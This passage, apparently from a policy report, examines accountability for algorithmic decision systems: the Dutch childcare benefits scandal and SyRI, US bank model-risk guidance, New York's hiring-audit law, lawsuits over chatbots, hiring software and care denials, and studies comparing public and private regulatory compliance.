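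The Dutch government disagreed, telling Amnesty International in 2021 that taking citizenship into account did not mean that nationality was a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because two applicants who differed only in whether they were Dutch could get different scores. The government had also accepted the data protection authority's conclusions a year earlier, as the state secretary for finance later reminded parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

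Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling but does not attribute all the harm to it. Almost half of the parents the government has recognised as victims were born abroad. This is worrying, but we can't tell from it how much the model contributed, because the nationality searches and low incomes could also have raised the figure.

The law probably did most of the financial damage, while the model and the nationality searches helped determine who suffered it. If the model had been fair, fewer foreign parents would have faced checks, but anyone with a missing signature could still have lost the whole benefit. If the law had been lenient, the biased model would still have delayed some parents' payments for no good reason, but few of them would have lost their homes.

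### Why the courts took so long

The Australian government ignored a tribunal's criticism of the debts raised under Robodebt, whereas the most powerful Dutch court repeatedly ruled in the department's favour.

Parents first had to object to the department, which sometimes took years to answer. Those who then went to court could eventually appeal to the judicial division of the Council of State, the same body that had advised the government to include a hardship clause. Its judges held that the law required full repayment. Some lower courts, including Rotterdam's in 2013, interpreted the law more leniently, but the Council overruled such judgments.

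These rulings affected far more people than the parents who had appealed. Bouwmeester explains that the department had no reason to change its all-or-nothing approach, because the courts had ruled that the law required it. A parent with a lawyer could argue her case perfectly and still lose, and her defeat would make it harder for the next parent to win.

On 23 October 2019 the Council reversed its position in two judgments, ruling that the department could decide how much to reclaim and had to make sure that the consequences were not disproportionate. Parliament had not rewritten Article 26 in the meantime, but the judges now found room for leniency in the law they had applied strictly for years.

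Legal scholars disagree about who is to blame. Some say parliament made the scandal possible by passing a draconian law, while others say the law always allowed the department and the judges to be reasonable. The 2019 judgments support the second view, but lawmakers had rejected a hardship clause and later demanded tougher enforcement, so a judge could reasonably have concluded that they wanted the law to be harsh.

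The Council's president admitted in January 2021 that the judges had cared too much about legal consistency and too little about what was happening to people. The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, thought the tradition of deferring to parliament had contributed. Other critics thought the Council was too close to the government.

### How the affair came to light

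The National Ombudsman published critical reports as early as 2013, and again in 2015 and 2017. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Only a few members of parliament did much about these warnings.

In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the department was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. The data protection authority received a tip about this in April 2017 and asked the department for an explanation. In July the department replied that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The department's director conceded in April 2019 that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete.

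In the same year, Australian officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about Robodebt, and he cleared the scheme. The Dutch authority kept investigating. It searched the department's systems, demanded documents and interviewed staff. It still could not establish everything, because an employee had deleted the results of his nationality searches, citing privacy rules, and the department had no records of how it trained the model before March 2016.

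Meanwhile Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented affected parents, kept challenging the department. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* published what they found, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for answers. Ministers routinely withheld documents, arguing that the documents contained officials' "personal opinions on policy". This made it very difficult for parliament to find out who had decided what.

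Parliament appointed an investigative committee in July 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), came out in December and found that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised lawmakers and judges. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

This was a much bigger political consequence than a company would normally face, but it may have had little effect on the people responsible. An election was only two months away, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next cabinet. Prosecutors had already decided not to open a criminal investigation of the tax administration.

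In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. The ministry should have deleted its data on Dutch people's second nationalities in January 2014 but kept and used it for years. A fine like this is a weak deterrent, because the ministry pays it with taxpayers' money.

A wider parliamentary inquiry into government fraud policy reported in February 2024. It blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

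### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 about 42,000 people had come forward as victims and 19,000 had been paid. According to the University of Antwerp, the original compensation fund was €500 million, about 50 times the estimated €10 million lost to the Bulgarian fraud.

The flat sum was supposed to get money to parents quickly. It more than covered some parents' losses, but those who had lost more needed an individual assessment, which was so complicated that they could expect to wait years. The scheme was still running in 2025. Amnesty International objected that it offered no compensation specifically for discrimination.

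That would require a parent to show that the department had treated her worse because of her origin, which is very difficult if she can't see how it chose whom to check. The Dutch human rights institute therefore decided to compare how often the department had selected people of foreign origin with how often it had selected people of Dutch origin. If the difference is large enough, the law presumes discrimination and the department has to prove otherwise. The institute also treats this as a matter of race, whereas the data protection authority had found discrimination only by nationality.

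### The court that stopped SyRI

While parents were still waiting for redress, another Dutch court stopped a fraud-detection system called System Risk Indication, or SyRI. It let public bodies combine their data, including data on work, taxes, benefits and housing, to find people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights organisations, a trade union federation and two writers had sued the state over it.

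On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the government may use new technology against fraud. But the government had refused to reveal the risk model, so neither the court nor the public could check how the system chose people or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal.

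The SyRI claimants succeeded partly because of how they brought the case. They challenged a whole system and did not have to show that it had ruined anybody, whereas a parent in the benefits affair was usually contesting her own debt under a law that the highest court had already interpreted against her. The claimants also relied on a human rights treaty. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they can set it aside if it conflicts with a treaty.

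Secrecy protected the government in the benefits affair, since parents could hardly challenge a model they didn't know about. But in the SyRI case it helped the claimants, because the government could not show that its safeguards worked. Organisations that sue on behalf of the public may therefore be a better check than individual appeals on software whose workings are secret, if they know the software exists.

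Even this success came more than five years after parliament approved the legislation. Haitsma (2025), in *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, notes that Dutch enforcement agencies continue to use software for profiling and that there is still little Dutch case law on the practice.

### What the government changed

The government removed the main causes of the affair. It ended the fraud team's programme in 2018 and had stopped using the risk model by 2019. In July 2020 it abolished the rule that had denied payment plans to parents labelled "intent or gross negligence". Article 26 now lets the department reclaim less if full repayment would be disproportionate.

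It is less clear that other agencies have learned from the affair. The data protection authority said in 2024 that little had changed. Haitsma describes similar discrimination at the student finance agency and the foreign ministry, which handles visa applications.

Dutch law has no single set of rules for profiling, so agencies have to combine human rights law with European data protection law, which requires an impact assessment for uses of data that could threaten people's rights. The EU's AI Act will add an assessment of fundamental rights for many high-risk systems. The human rights institute published standards for risk profiling in 2025. Officials still can't easily tell from these rules and standards whether they may use a person's postcode, for example.

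The interior ministry is writing a guide to help with this, called the Algoritmekader ("algorithm framework"). Haitsma studied its development for eight months in 2024. He interviewed seven officials, joined the working group on discrimination and read internal documents. He has since worked for the ministry as a consultant, but his conclusions are fairly critical of it.

The guide exists largely because parliament kept asking what the ministry would do to prevent another scandal. In that sense public accountability worked. The ministry brought together lawyers, engineers and academics, and published its drafts for anyone to comment on. But few people attended the working group, and only a handful commented on each new version.

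The working group also had no citizen representatives. One official reasoned that citizens would not use the guide. The group deliberately left out non-profit organisations so that civil servants could discuss difficult cases in confidence. This may have made the discussions more honest, but it excluded the people most likely to know how discrimination happens in practice.

Haitsma's most important finding is that the ministry did not check whether its policies worked. An official told him that if parliament asked for a protocol against discrimination, the ministry wrote one but did not check whether anybody used it or whether discrimination "decreased or not". The ministry also did nothing about criticism of the algorithm register unless a member of parliament raised it.

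Even a good process might not be enough. Amsterdam took great care over a welfare algorithm called Smart Check and still abandoned it, partly over concerns about discrimination. But the ministry could at least find out whether things are improving by asking each agency how often it selects people of Dutch and foreign origin for checks, and how often those checks find a real problem. If an agency checks one group twice as often but finds fewer problems in it, it should change how it selects people. Agencies should also check some people at random, because otherwise they will never learn about mistakes made by people their software doesn't select.

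## How companies are checked: bank supervisors, hiring audits and lawsuits

Some companies face close inspection, even though companies don't have to answer to a parliament or list their software in a public register. US banks are the strongest example. Their supervisors can examine a bank's software before anyone complains, and from 2011 they expected banks to have their models tested by people who hadn't built them. Employers and health insurers face weaker checks, and people harmed by their software may have to sue.

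### How banks test their models

A bank's model turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower won't repay. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how banks should control the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, had several parts:

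- Inventory. The bank lists the models it is using, is developing or has recently retired.
- Model validation. People independent of those who built or use the model test its design, data and output. They also test models that the bank bought from a vendor.
- Outcomes analysis. This part of validation compares the model's predictions with what really happened.
- Monitoring. Staff check whether changes in customers or markets have made the model less reliable, and review each model at least once a year.
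- Effective challenge. The people who criticise a model need the incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to get them fixed.

If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 500 do, the validators should find out why, and the bank should then correct the model or restrict its use. Government examiners can read the validators' work and press the bank to act if it has done nothing.

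This system might have prevented some of the government failures described earlier. A validator who recalculated a few dozen scores would probably have noticed that the Dutch probation service was using the wrong formulas. Robodebt also lacked effective challenge, since David Mason was competent to question income averaging but didn't have the influence to stop it.

Banks test lending models because a bad one can lose them a lot of money, but they have less reason to look for errors that mostly harm other people. A bank can't do an outcomes analysis on loans it never made, so if a model wrongly rejects 300 people who would have repaid, the bank may never find out. It loses some profit, while each of those people may lose the chance to buy a home. American law separately prohibits discrimination in lending, but SR 11-7 was mainly meant to protect banks from losses caused by their own models.

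It is also hard to tell how well the guidance worked. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks spent heavily on regular validation and documentation because of it. That spending shows that banks took the guidance seriously, but not how many bad models they caught, and supervisors publish little of what they find.

### The weaker guidance of April 2026

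On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, is much less demanding:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those the Federal Reserve supervises, with less expected of simpler ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
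| Models | Quantitative methods in general | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or most fixed-rule software |
| Validators | Generally staff with no part in building or using the model | No set structure, as long as the review is rigorous |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Main harms | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
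| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI can take actions such as making a payment.

The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". So an examiner can no longer object just because a bank has skipped validation. The agencies can still act if a bank's poor control of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

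Banks had asked for changes. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, argued that the old guidance predated generative AI and created uncertainty that made it harder to innovate (ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, 2026). He has a point about small banks, which may use only a few simple models and don't need a validation department. The OCC had already told them in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model every year.

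The weaker guidance on independence is harder to defend. The new guidance still recommends that a model's critics be independent enough to stay objective, but it lets the bank decide what that means. A team that wants to launch a profitable loan product has a reason to judge its own model leniently. US federal agencies have the same conflict of interest when they rate their own systems.

Because fixed-rule software is excluded, a bank that used a crude formula to calculate what customers owed, as Robodebt did, would probably not have to treat it as a model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. That guidance had an appendix on whether credit scoring complied with the law, which matters more to borrowers than most of what banks validate.

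### Examining generative AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they considered it "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a reason to write flexible rules, but also to test the software more carefully. Banks still have to manage the risks of this AI under their general procedures. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers had to sort out many of the problems themselves.

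Examiners kept asking about AI, though. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about it in every routine examination, including whether banks had kill switches. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners can use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

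The OCC then partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduced a framework for its examiners. The bulletin is about ordinary AI, which a recent executive order renamed "super intelligence". The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human had reviewed it.

Examiners are to focus more on a system's possible consequences than on how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. This is a better test than the one in the April guidance, which would not cover the simple program if it only followed fixed rules. The framework also covers testing, human oversight, vendors and whether the bank can recover if an AI agent fails.

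However, the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards (the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026), and mostly describes what a bank "may" do. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also warned that recent policies make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, and that this could obstruct their oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Examiners can ask whether a bank has a kill switch, but asking is less useful if they have little power to act on an inadequate answer.

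Regulators also seem most worried about threats to the financial system. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that American regulators were asking banks about Chinese technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control of autonomous systems. Its unnamed sources feared cyberattacks and rogue agents. These are serious risks, but a model that wrongly refuses mortgages to a few thousand people won't make a bank fail, so regulators focused on such threats could easily miss it.

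### New York's audits of hiring software

Employers have no equivalent of a bank examiner. New York City tried to make up for this with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must pay an independent auditor to check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the software.

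The auditor compares how often the software favours each group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software puts 60 of the men and 45 of the women through to an interview:

- Selection rate for men: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Selection rate for women: 45 ÷ 200 = 22.5%
- Impact ratio for women: 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law and can keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still score well in an audit.

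*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. Five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

The researchers could not show that any employer had broken the law, even though their findings look like widespread noncompliance. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The employer decides whether any of these is true and doesn't have to explain its decision. Two employers could therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one of them would need an audit.

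An employer might have no audit on its website because it doesn't use hiring software, has concluded that its software is exempt, or has never heard of the law. It might also have done an audit and hidden the results. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance".

The "principal basis" test gives US federal agencies a similar loophole, but they must publish a summary of their reasons if they reject OMB's presumption that a system is high-impact. A New York employer that uses its loophole doesn't have to publish an explanation, so the federal rule is stronger on this point.

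Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a bad audit would give the claimants evidence. An employer with poor results might therefore prefer to risk the fine, which could help explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

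For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours trying to find every audit, and had found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all of that software.

Their other main finding is that the published ratios can be misleading because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a screening, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants don't state their sex, and none of them pass. If all 40 were women, the women's pass rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. This is the worst case, but the auditor can't rule it out without the missing data. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such gaps, they found that many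 tools' ratios could be below 0.8.

Even a diligent job seeker would struggle to follow an employer's audits over time, because the city keeps no central collection of them and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website while the researchers were still checking their data.

### The regulator that found one problem

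The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the auditors' findings for the two years to June 2025.

The department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped it understand the audits.

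People who wanted to complain had trouble getting through. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline to ask about hiring software, and 75% of their test calls never reached the department. Many applicants also wouldn't have known they had anything to complain about. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were behaving well.

This is partly a government failure, because the companies escaped scrutiny when a public regulator did its job badly. The failure became known only because another public body audited the regulator. Private companies may be easier to hold to account where the government itself is well audited.

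The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. The department has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients about the department's enforcement in general. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. But employers still decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them, and better enforcement can't fully make up for that.

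### A survey of Australian financial firms

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms, ran a survey closer to the Dutch one of government AI. For *Beware the gap* (2024), it asked 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers about AI that affected consumers. They reported 624 uses, including some still in development.

Most firms had been fairly cautious and generally used AI to support human decisions. But 61% planned to use more of it within a year, and ASIC worried that their controls would not keep up. Nearly half had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling consumers about AI. One firm used a "black box" model for credit scores, so nobody could explain which facts had raised or lowered an applicant's score.

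These results are about as discouraging as the Dutch ones. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from them which sector was more careful, and both relied on organisations' own reports. But they suggest that poor preparation is not limited to government.

ASIC did not name the firms, so a customer of the firm with the black-box model had no way to know that she should ask about her score. The Dutch auditors, by contrast, named the organisations behind the nine algorithms they tested in 2022.

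### What it takes to sue

If regulators miss a problem at a company, the people it harmed may be able to sue. A lawsuit can compensate them, make other companies more careful and force the company to hand over documents that no journalist could obtain. The claimant normally has to show that the company broke a legal duty and that the breach caused her a loss.

This was easy in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its real policy did not allow claims after the trip.

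The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims online, rejected this argument in February 2024, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

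Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and access to a tribunal cheap enough to use for a claim of a few hundred dollars. Most people harmed by an automated decision have neither. They usually see only the result, such as a rejection email, and don't know whether software was involved.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He had to infer discrimination from the pattern of rejections. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claim.

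Workday was not the employer, so the first question was whether Mobley could sue it. In July 2024 the judge allowed the main claims to proceed because Workday might have acted as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling matters beyond Workday because, if only employers were liable, Mobley might have had to bring a hundred separate cases, and the employers might not have known how the software worked.

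In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. But more than two years after Mobley sued, the court had not decided whether the software discriminates.

The third case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They claimed the insurer used the program to cut off payments for elderly patients against their doctors' advice. One of the two patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family said they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care after the insurer stopped paying. UnitedHealth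 says the program only guides staff and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The lawsuit became famous for its claim that the program had a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the families also said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, out of 100,000 patients denied care, about 200 would appeal and 180 would win. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99,800 denials may be lower than 90%. But even if it were only 10%, nearly 10,000 patients would have lost care they were entitled to, with the mistake left uncorrected.

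In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, partly because the company had promised in its own documents that medical staff would make the decisions. He also excused the families from finishing the official appeals process, which can take longer than a very ill patient has to live. He did not decide how much the program had influenced the decisions.

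Proving such cases is expensive. Claimants need the company's records and experts to analyse them, and the company can contest every request. Most of these cases therefore depend, as the Robodebt claim did, on a group action and a law firm willing to take the risk.

Many American companies avoid group actions by putting arbitration clauses in their contracts. These clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and since a 2011 Supreme Court decision they can usually also stop customers from suing as a group. The hearings are normally private, so a customer may win her money back without other customers learning about the fault.

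Settlements can have a similar effect. *Null Compliance* mentions an early American case about hiring software, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused a company of automatically screening out older applicants. The case was settled in 2023, so it produced no ruling on how the law applies to less obvious cases, such as software that gives older people only slightly lower scores.

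Companies seem to face a growing number of lawsuits. Generative AI cases in the United States rose by 978%, to nearly 11 times as many, between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that American Banker cites. But hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so the risk of being sued for a given amount of use may well have fallen. The same report found that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage. This could make companies more careful, because they would have to pay for their mistakes, but it could also leave victims with nothing if the company can't pay.

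### When customers can leave

Some people think companies need fewer of these checks because customers punish bad behaviour, and this is partly right. Newspapers around the world covered the Air Canada case, and the embarrassment probably cost the airline more than C$812. Passengers who thought it had treated Moffatt badly could book with another airline on some routes, and other companies had a good reason to check their own chatbots' answers.

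But Moffatt was a customer who could see what had gone wrong. Job applicants aren't the software's customers, and they are in a much worse position. An employer will drop a tool that recommends hopeless candidates, but it is unlikely to notice good candidates whom the tool rejected. If it hires one excellent person from the software's shortlist, it has no obvious reason to check the rejected applicants.

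Applicants also can't easily escape the software by applying elsewhere if other employers use it too. If a tool used by a hundred employers marks people down for their age, an older applicant may get a hundred rejections. Borrowers could have the same problem if several banks bought their credit model from one vendor.

Patients usually choose their insurer before they know how it will treat them when they are ill. An old man with a broken leg can't wait for the next enrolment period to compare policies. His insurer might save money if he left, because people who need expensive care are often the least profitable customers. His threat to leave would then give the company no reason to treat him better, and might give it a reason to treat him worse.

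Local Law 144 was partly meant to let applicants avoid employers with worrying audits, which would give those employers a reason to buy fairer software. But Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on a study it did with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Those who do find a notice can ask for another way to apply, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. This means many applicants can be sure of avoiding the software only by not applying.

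## Public and private organisations under the same rules

The Dutch audits of government algorithms and the Australian survey of financial firms both found poor preparation, but their questions and the software they covered differed. A fairer comparison would be between public and private organisations that do the same work under the same law. Researchers can make that comparison in the United States, where governments and private owners both run hospitals, power plants and water utilities.

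Suppose a city and a company each run a hospital with a boiler, and the same law limits pollution from both. Researchers can compare how well the hospitals comply because both have similar chances to break the law, a violation means the same thing at each, and the same regulator keeps the records. None of this would be true of a tax office and an online shop. The city's hospital might still have an older boiler or less money, so researchers have to allow for such differences.

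No study seems to have compared the errors that AI systems make in public and private organisations under the same rules. The closest evidence is about environmental law and how hospitals test their AI.

### Air pollution and drinking water

Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under two American laws, using the Environmental Protection Agency's records:

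| | Public | Private | Law | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 346 | 2,756 | Clean Air Act | 2000–2011 |
| Hospitals | 186 | 823 | Clean Air Act | 2000–2011 |
| Water utilities serving at least 10,000 people | 3,797 | 480 | Safe Drinking Water Act | 2010–2013 |

They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For plants and hospitals, they accounted for whether the facility was a major source of pollution, how recently regulators had inspected or penalised it, and whether it had broken the rules the year before. For utilities, they accounted for factors including the water source, the number of people served and the age of the system. Both analyses also accounted for the state, the year, and local income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up.

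Public facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance:

| | Public compared with similar private facilities | Approximate difference per 1,000 facilities a year |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | 10 more facilities |
| High-priority violations of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | 10 more facilities |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | 20 more violations |
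| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | 180 more violations |

A high-priority violator is a facility that fails, often persistently, to meet a core requirement such as a pollution limit. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or it skips a required treatment, and a monitoring violation if it doesn't test the water properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro thought monitoring violations were a better indicator of management quality, because even a well-run utility may draw its water from a dirty river.

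Most of these differences are small. Only about 11% of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so a 9% increase is about one percentage point. The result may not hold for other industries. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Regulators also seemed to treat public violators more leniently. They were 20% less likely to fine a public plant or hospital than a private one. They were also 1% less likely to impose any punitive measure on a public plant or hospital, and 3% less likely to take formal action against a public water utility, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence of leniency is therefore weaker than the evidence on violations.

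### Why public bodies might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro explained the results by comparing the costs of obeying the law with the costs of breaking it. A company can often pay for new equipment by charging its customers more. A city may need politicians to approve higher water bills, and they may refuse because voters would be angry.

A public body may also face milder consequences for breaking the law. A company can lose customers and investors, and a regulator can threaten to close it. A regulator can't realistically close a city's only water supply, and if it fines the city, the people who drink the bad water have to pay the fine.

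Public bodies may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite laws protecting the environment and endangered species. It lost a series of administrative and court decisions, then won an exemption from Congress.

This complicates the idea that public accountability makes organisations safer. A water manager who answers to voters may feel more pressure to keep bills low than to replace old pipes, especially if voters can see their bills but not the contamination. However, the study did not measure how closely voters, auditors or journalists watched each facility. Its results suggest that public accountability did not make up for the disadvantages of public ownership, but public facilities could have done worse without that accountability.

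Konisky also warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, he said that privatisation could cause other problems, such as a loss of accountability and overspending on infrastructure. Governments could instead give public bodies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

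### Later studies of drinking water

Other researchers have mostly confirmed that public utilities have more health violations, but they disagree about monitoring. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, found that public water systems broke the rules on contaminants and treatment more often than private ones but had fewer monitoring and reporting violations. Konisky and Teodoro had found the opposite on monitoring, which they considered the better sign of how well managers did their jobs. Fu and colleagues also found that differences between municipalities explained much of the variation.

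A larger 2018 study, which covered 17,900 water systems between 1982 and 2015 (Crandall, 2018, *Is your facility’s drinking water safe?*), also linked private ownership to better compliance. Private water companies have used this finding to promote themselves, and their trade association paid for a follow-up analysis that favoured them (Water Finance & Management, *New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water*). The funding is a reason to check the follow-up carefully, but it doesn't count against the original study.

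A 2025 study found that places with unsafe or unreliable water often had fewer private systems. But one of its researchers, Segrè Cohen, said that "privatization alone is not a solution", because local enforcement and community needs also matter (The University Network's *New Study Reveals US Hotspots for Unsafe Drinking Water*).

All of these studies depend on government records, which have gaps. Federal auditors found in 2011 that states underreported violations to the Environmental Protection Agency. Konisky and Teodoro argued that any bias would probably hide more public violations than private ones, so the true difference would be larger than the recorded one. GAO's *Private Water Utilities* also called for better data on who owns each utility. If the records list some private utilities as public, the comparison will be less accurate.

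### From water to software

The cost explanation probably applies to software too. An agency that finds a fault in its benefits system may have to ask politicians for the money to fix it. A regulator may also hesitate to make the agency switch the system off, since thousands of people could miss their payments. When Dutch inspectors wanted the probation service to suspend its faulty risk tool, the service objected that this would disrupt its work.

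The measurements are much harder to transfer to AI. A laboratory can compare the level of a contaminant in water with a legal limit, but there is usually no legal limit on how many honest people a fraud detector may flag. Public and private software also often come under different rules. OMB's memorandum covers federal agencies, for example, while the guidance on model validation covers banks, so a bank and a benefits agency could make the same mistake and only one of them would have broken a rule.

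The environmental studies are therefore a good reason not to assume that public bodies are more careful. But we can't infer from them whether government software makes more errors than private software, let alone 9% more.

### How many hospitals test their AI

Hospitals provide more direct evidence because public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals use AI for the same tasks. In 2023 the American Hospital Association, a trade group, began asking hospitals about predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. Researchers analysed only the answers from non-federal hospitals, so "government" here means hospitals owned by states, counties and cities. OMB's rules for federal agencies don't apply to these hospitals.

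About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 analysis used predictive AI. Of those that did, 61% had tested it for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Local tests matter because a model that works well in a large city hospital may work badly in a rural one with older patients.

The 2024 survey seemed to show a big improvement, with 82% of users testing for accuracy and 74% for bias. But these figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, whereas the 2023 figures match the share that had tested all or most of them. The improvement is smaller if we use the same definition for both years:

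| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 45% | 57% |

By 2024, hardly any more hospitals were testing their models, but those that did were testing more of them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the "all or most" figures, which differ slightly from the university's because the samples differ.

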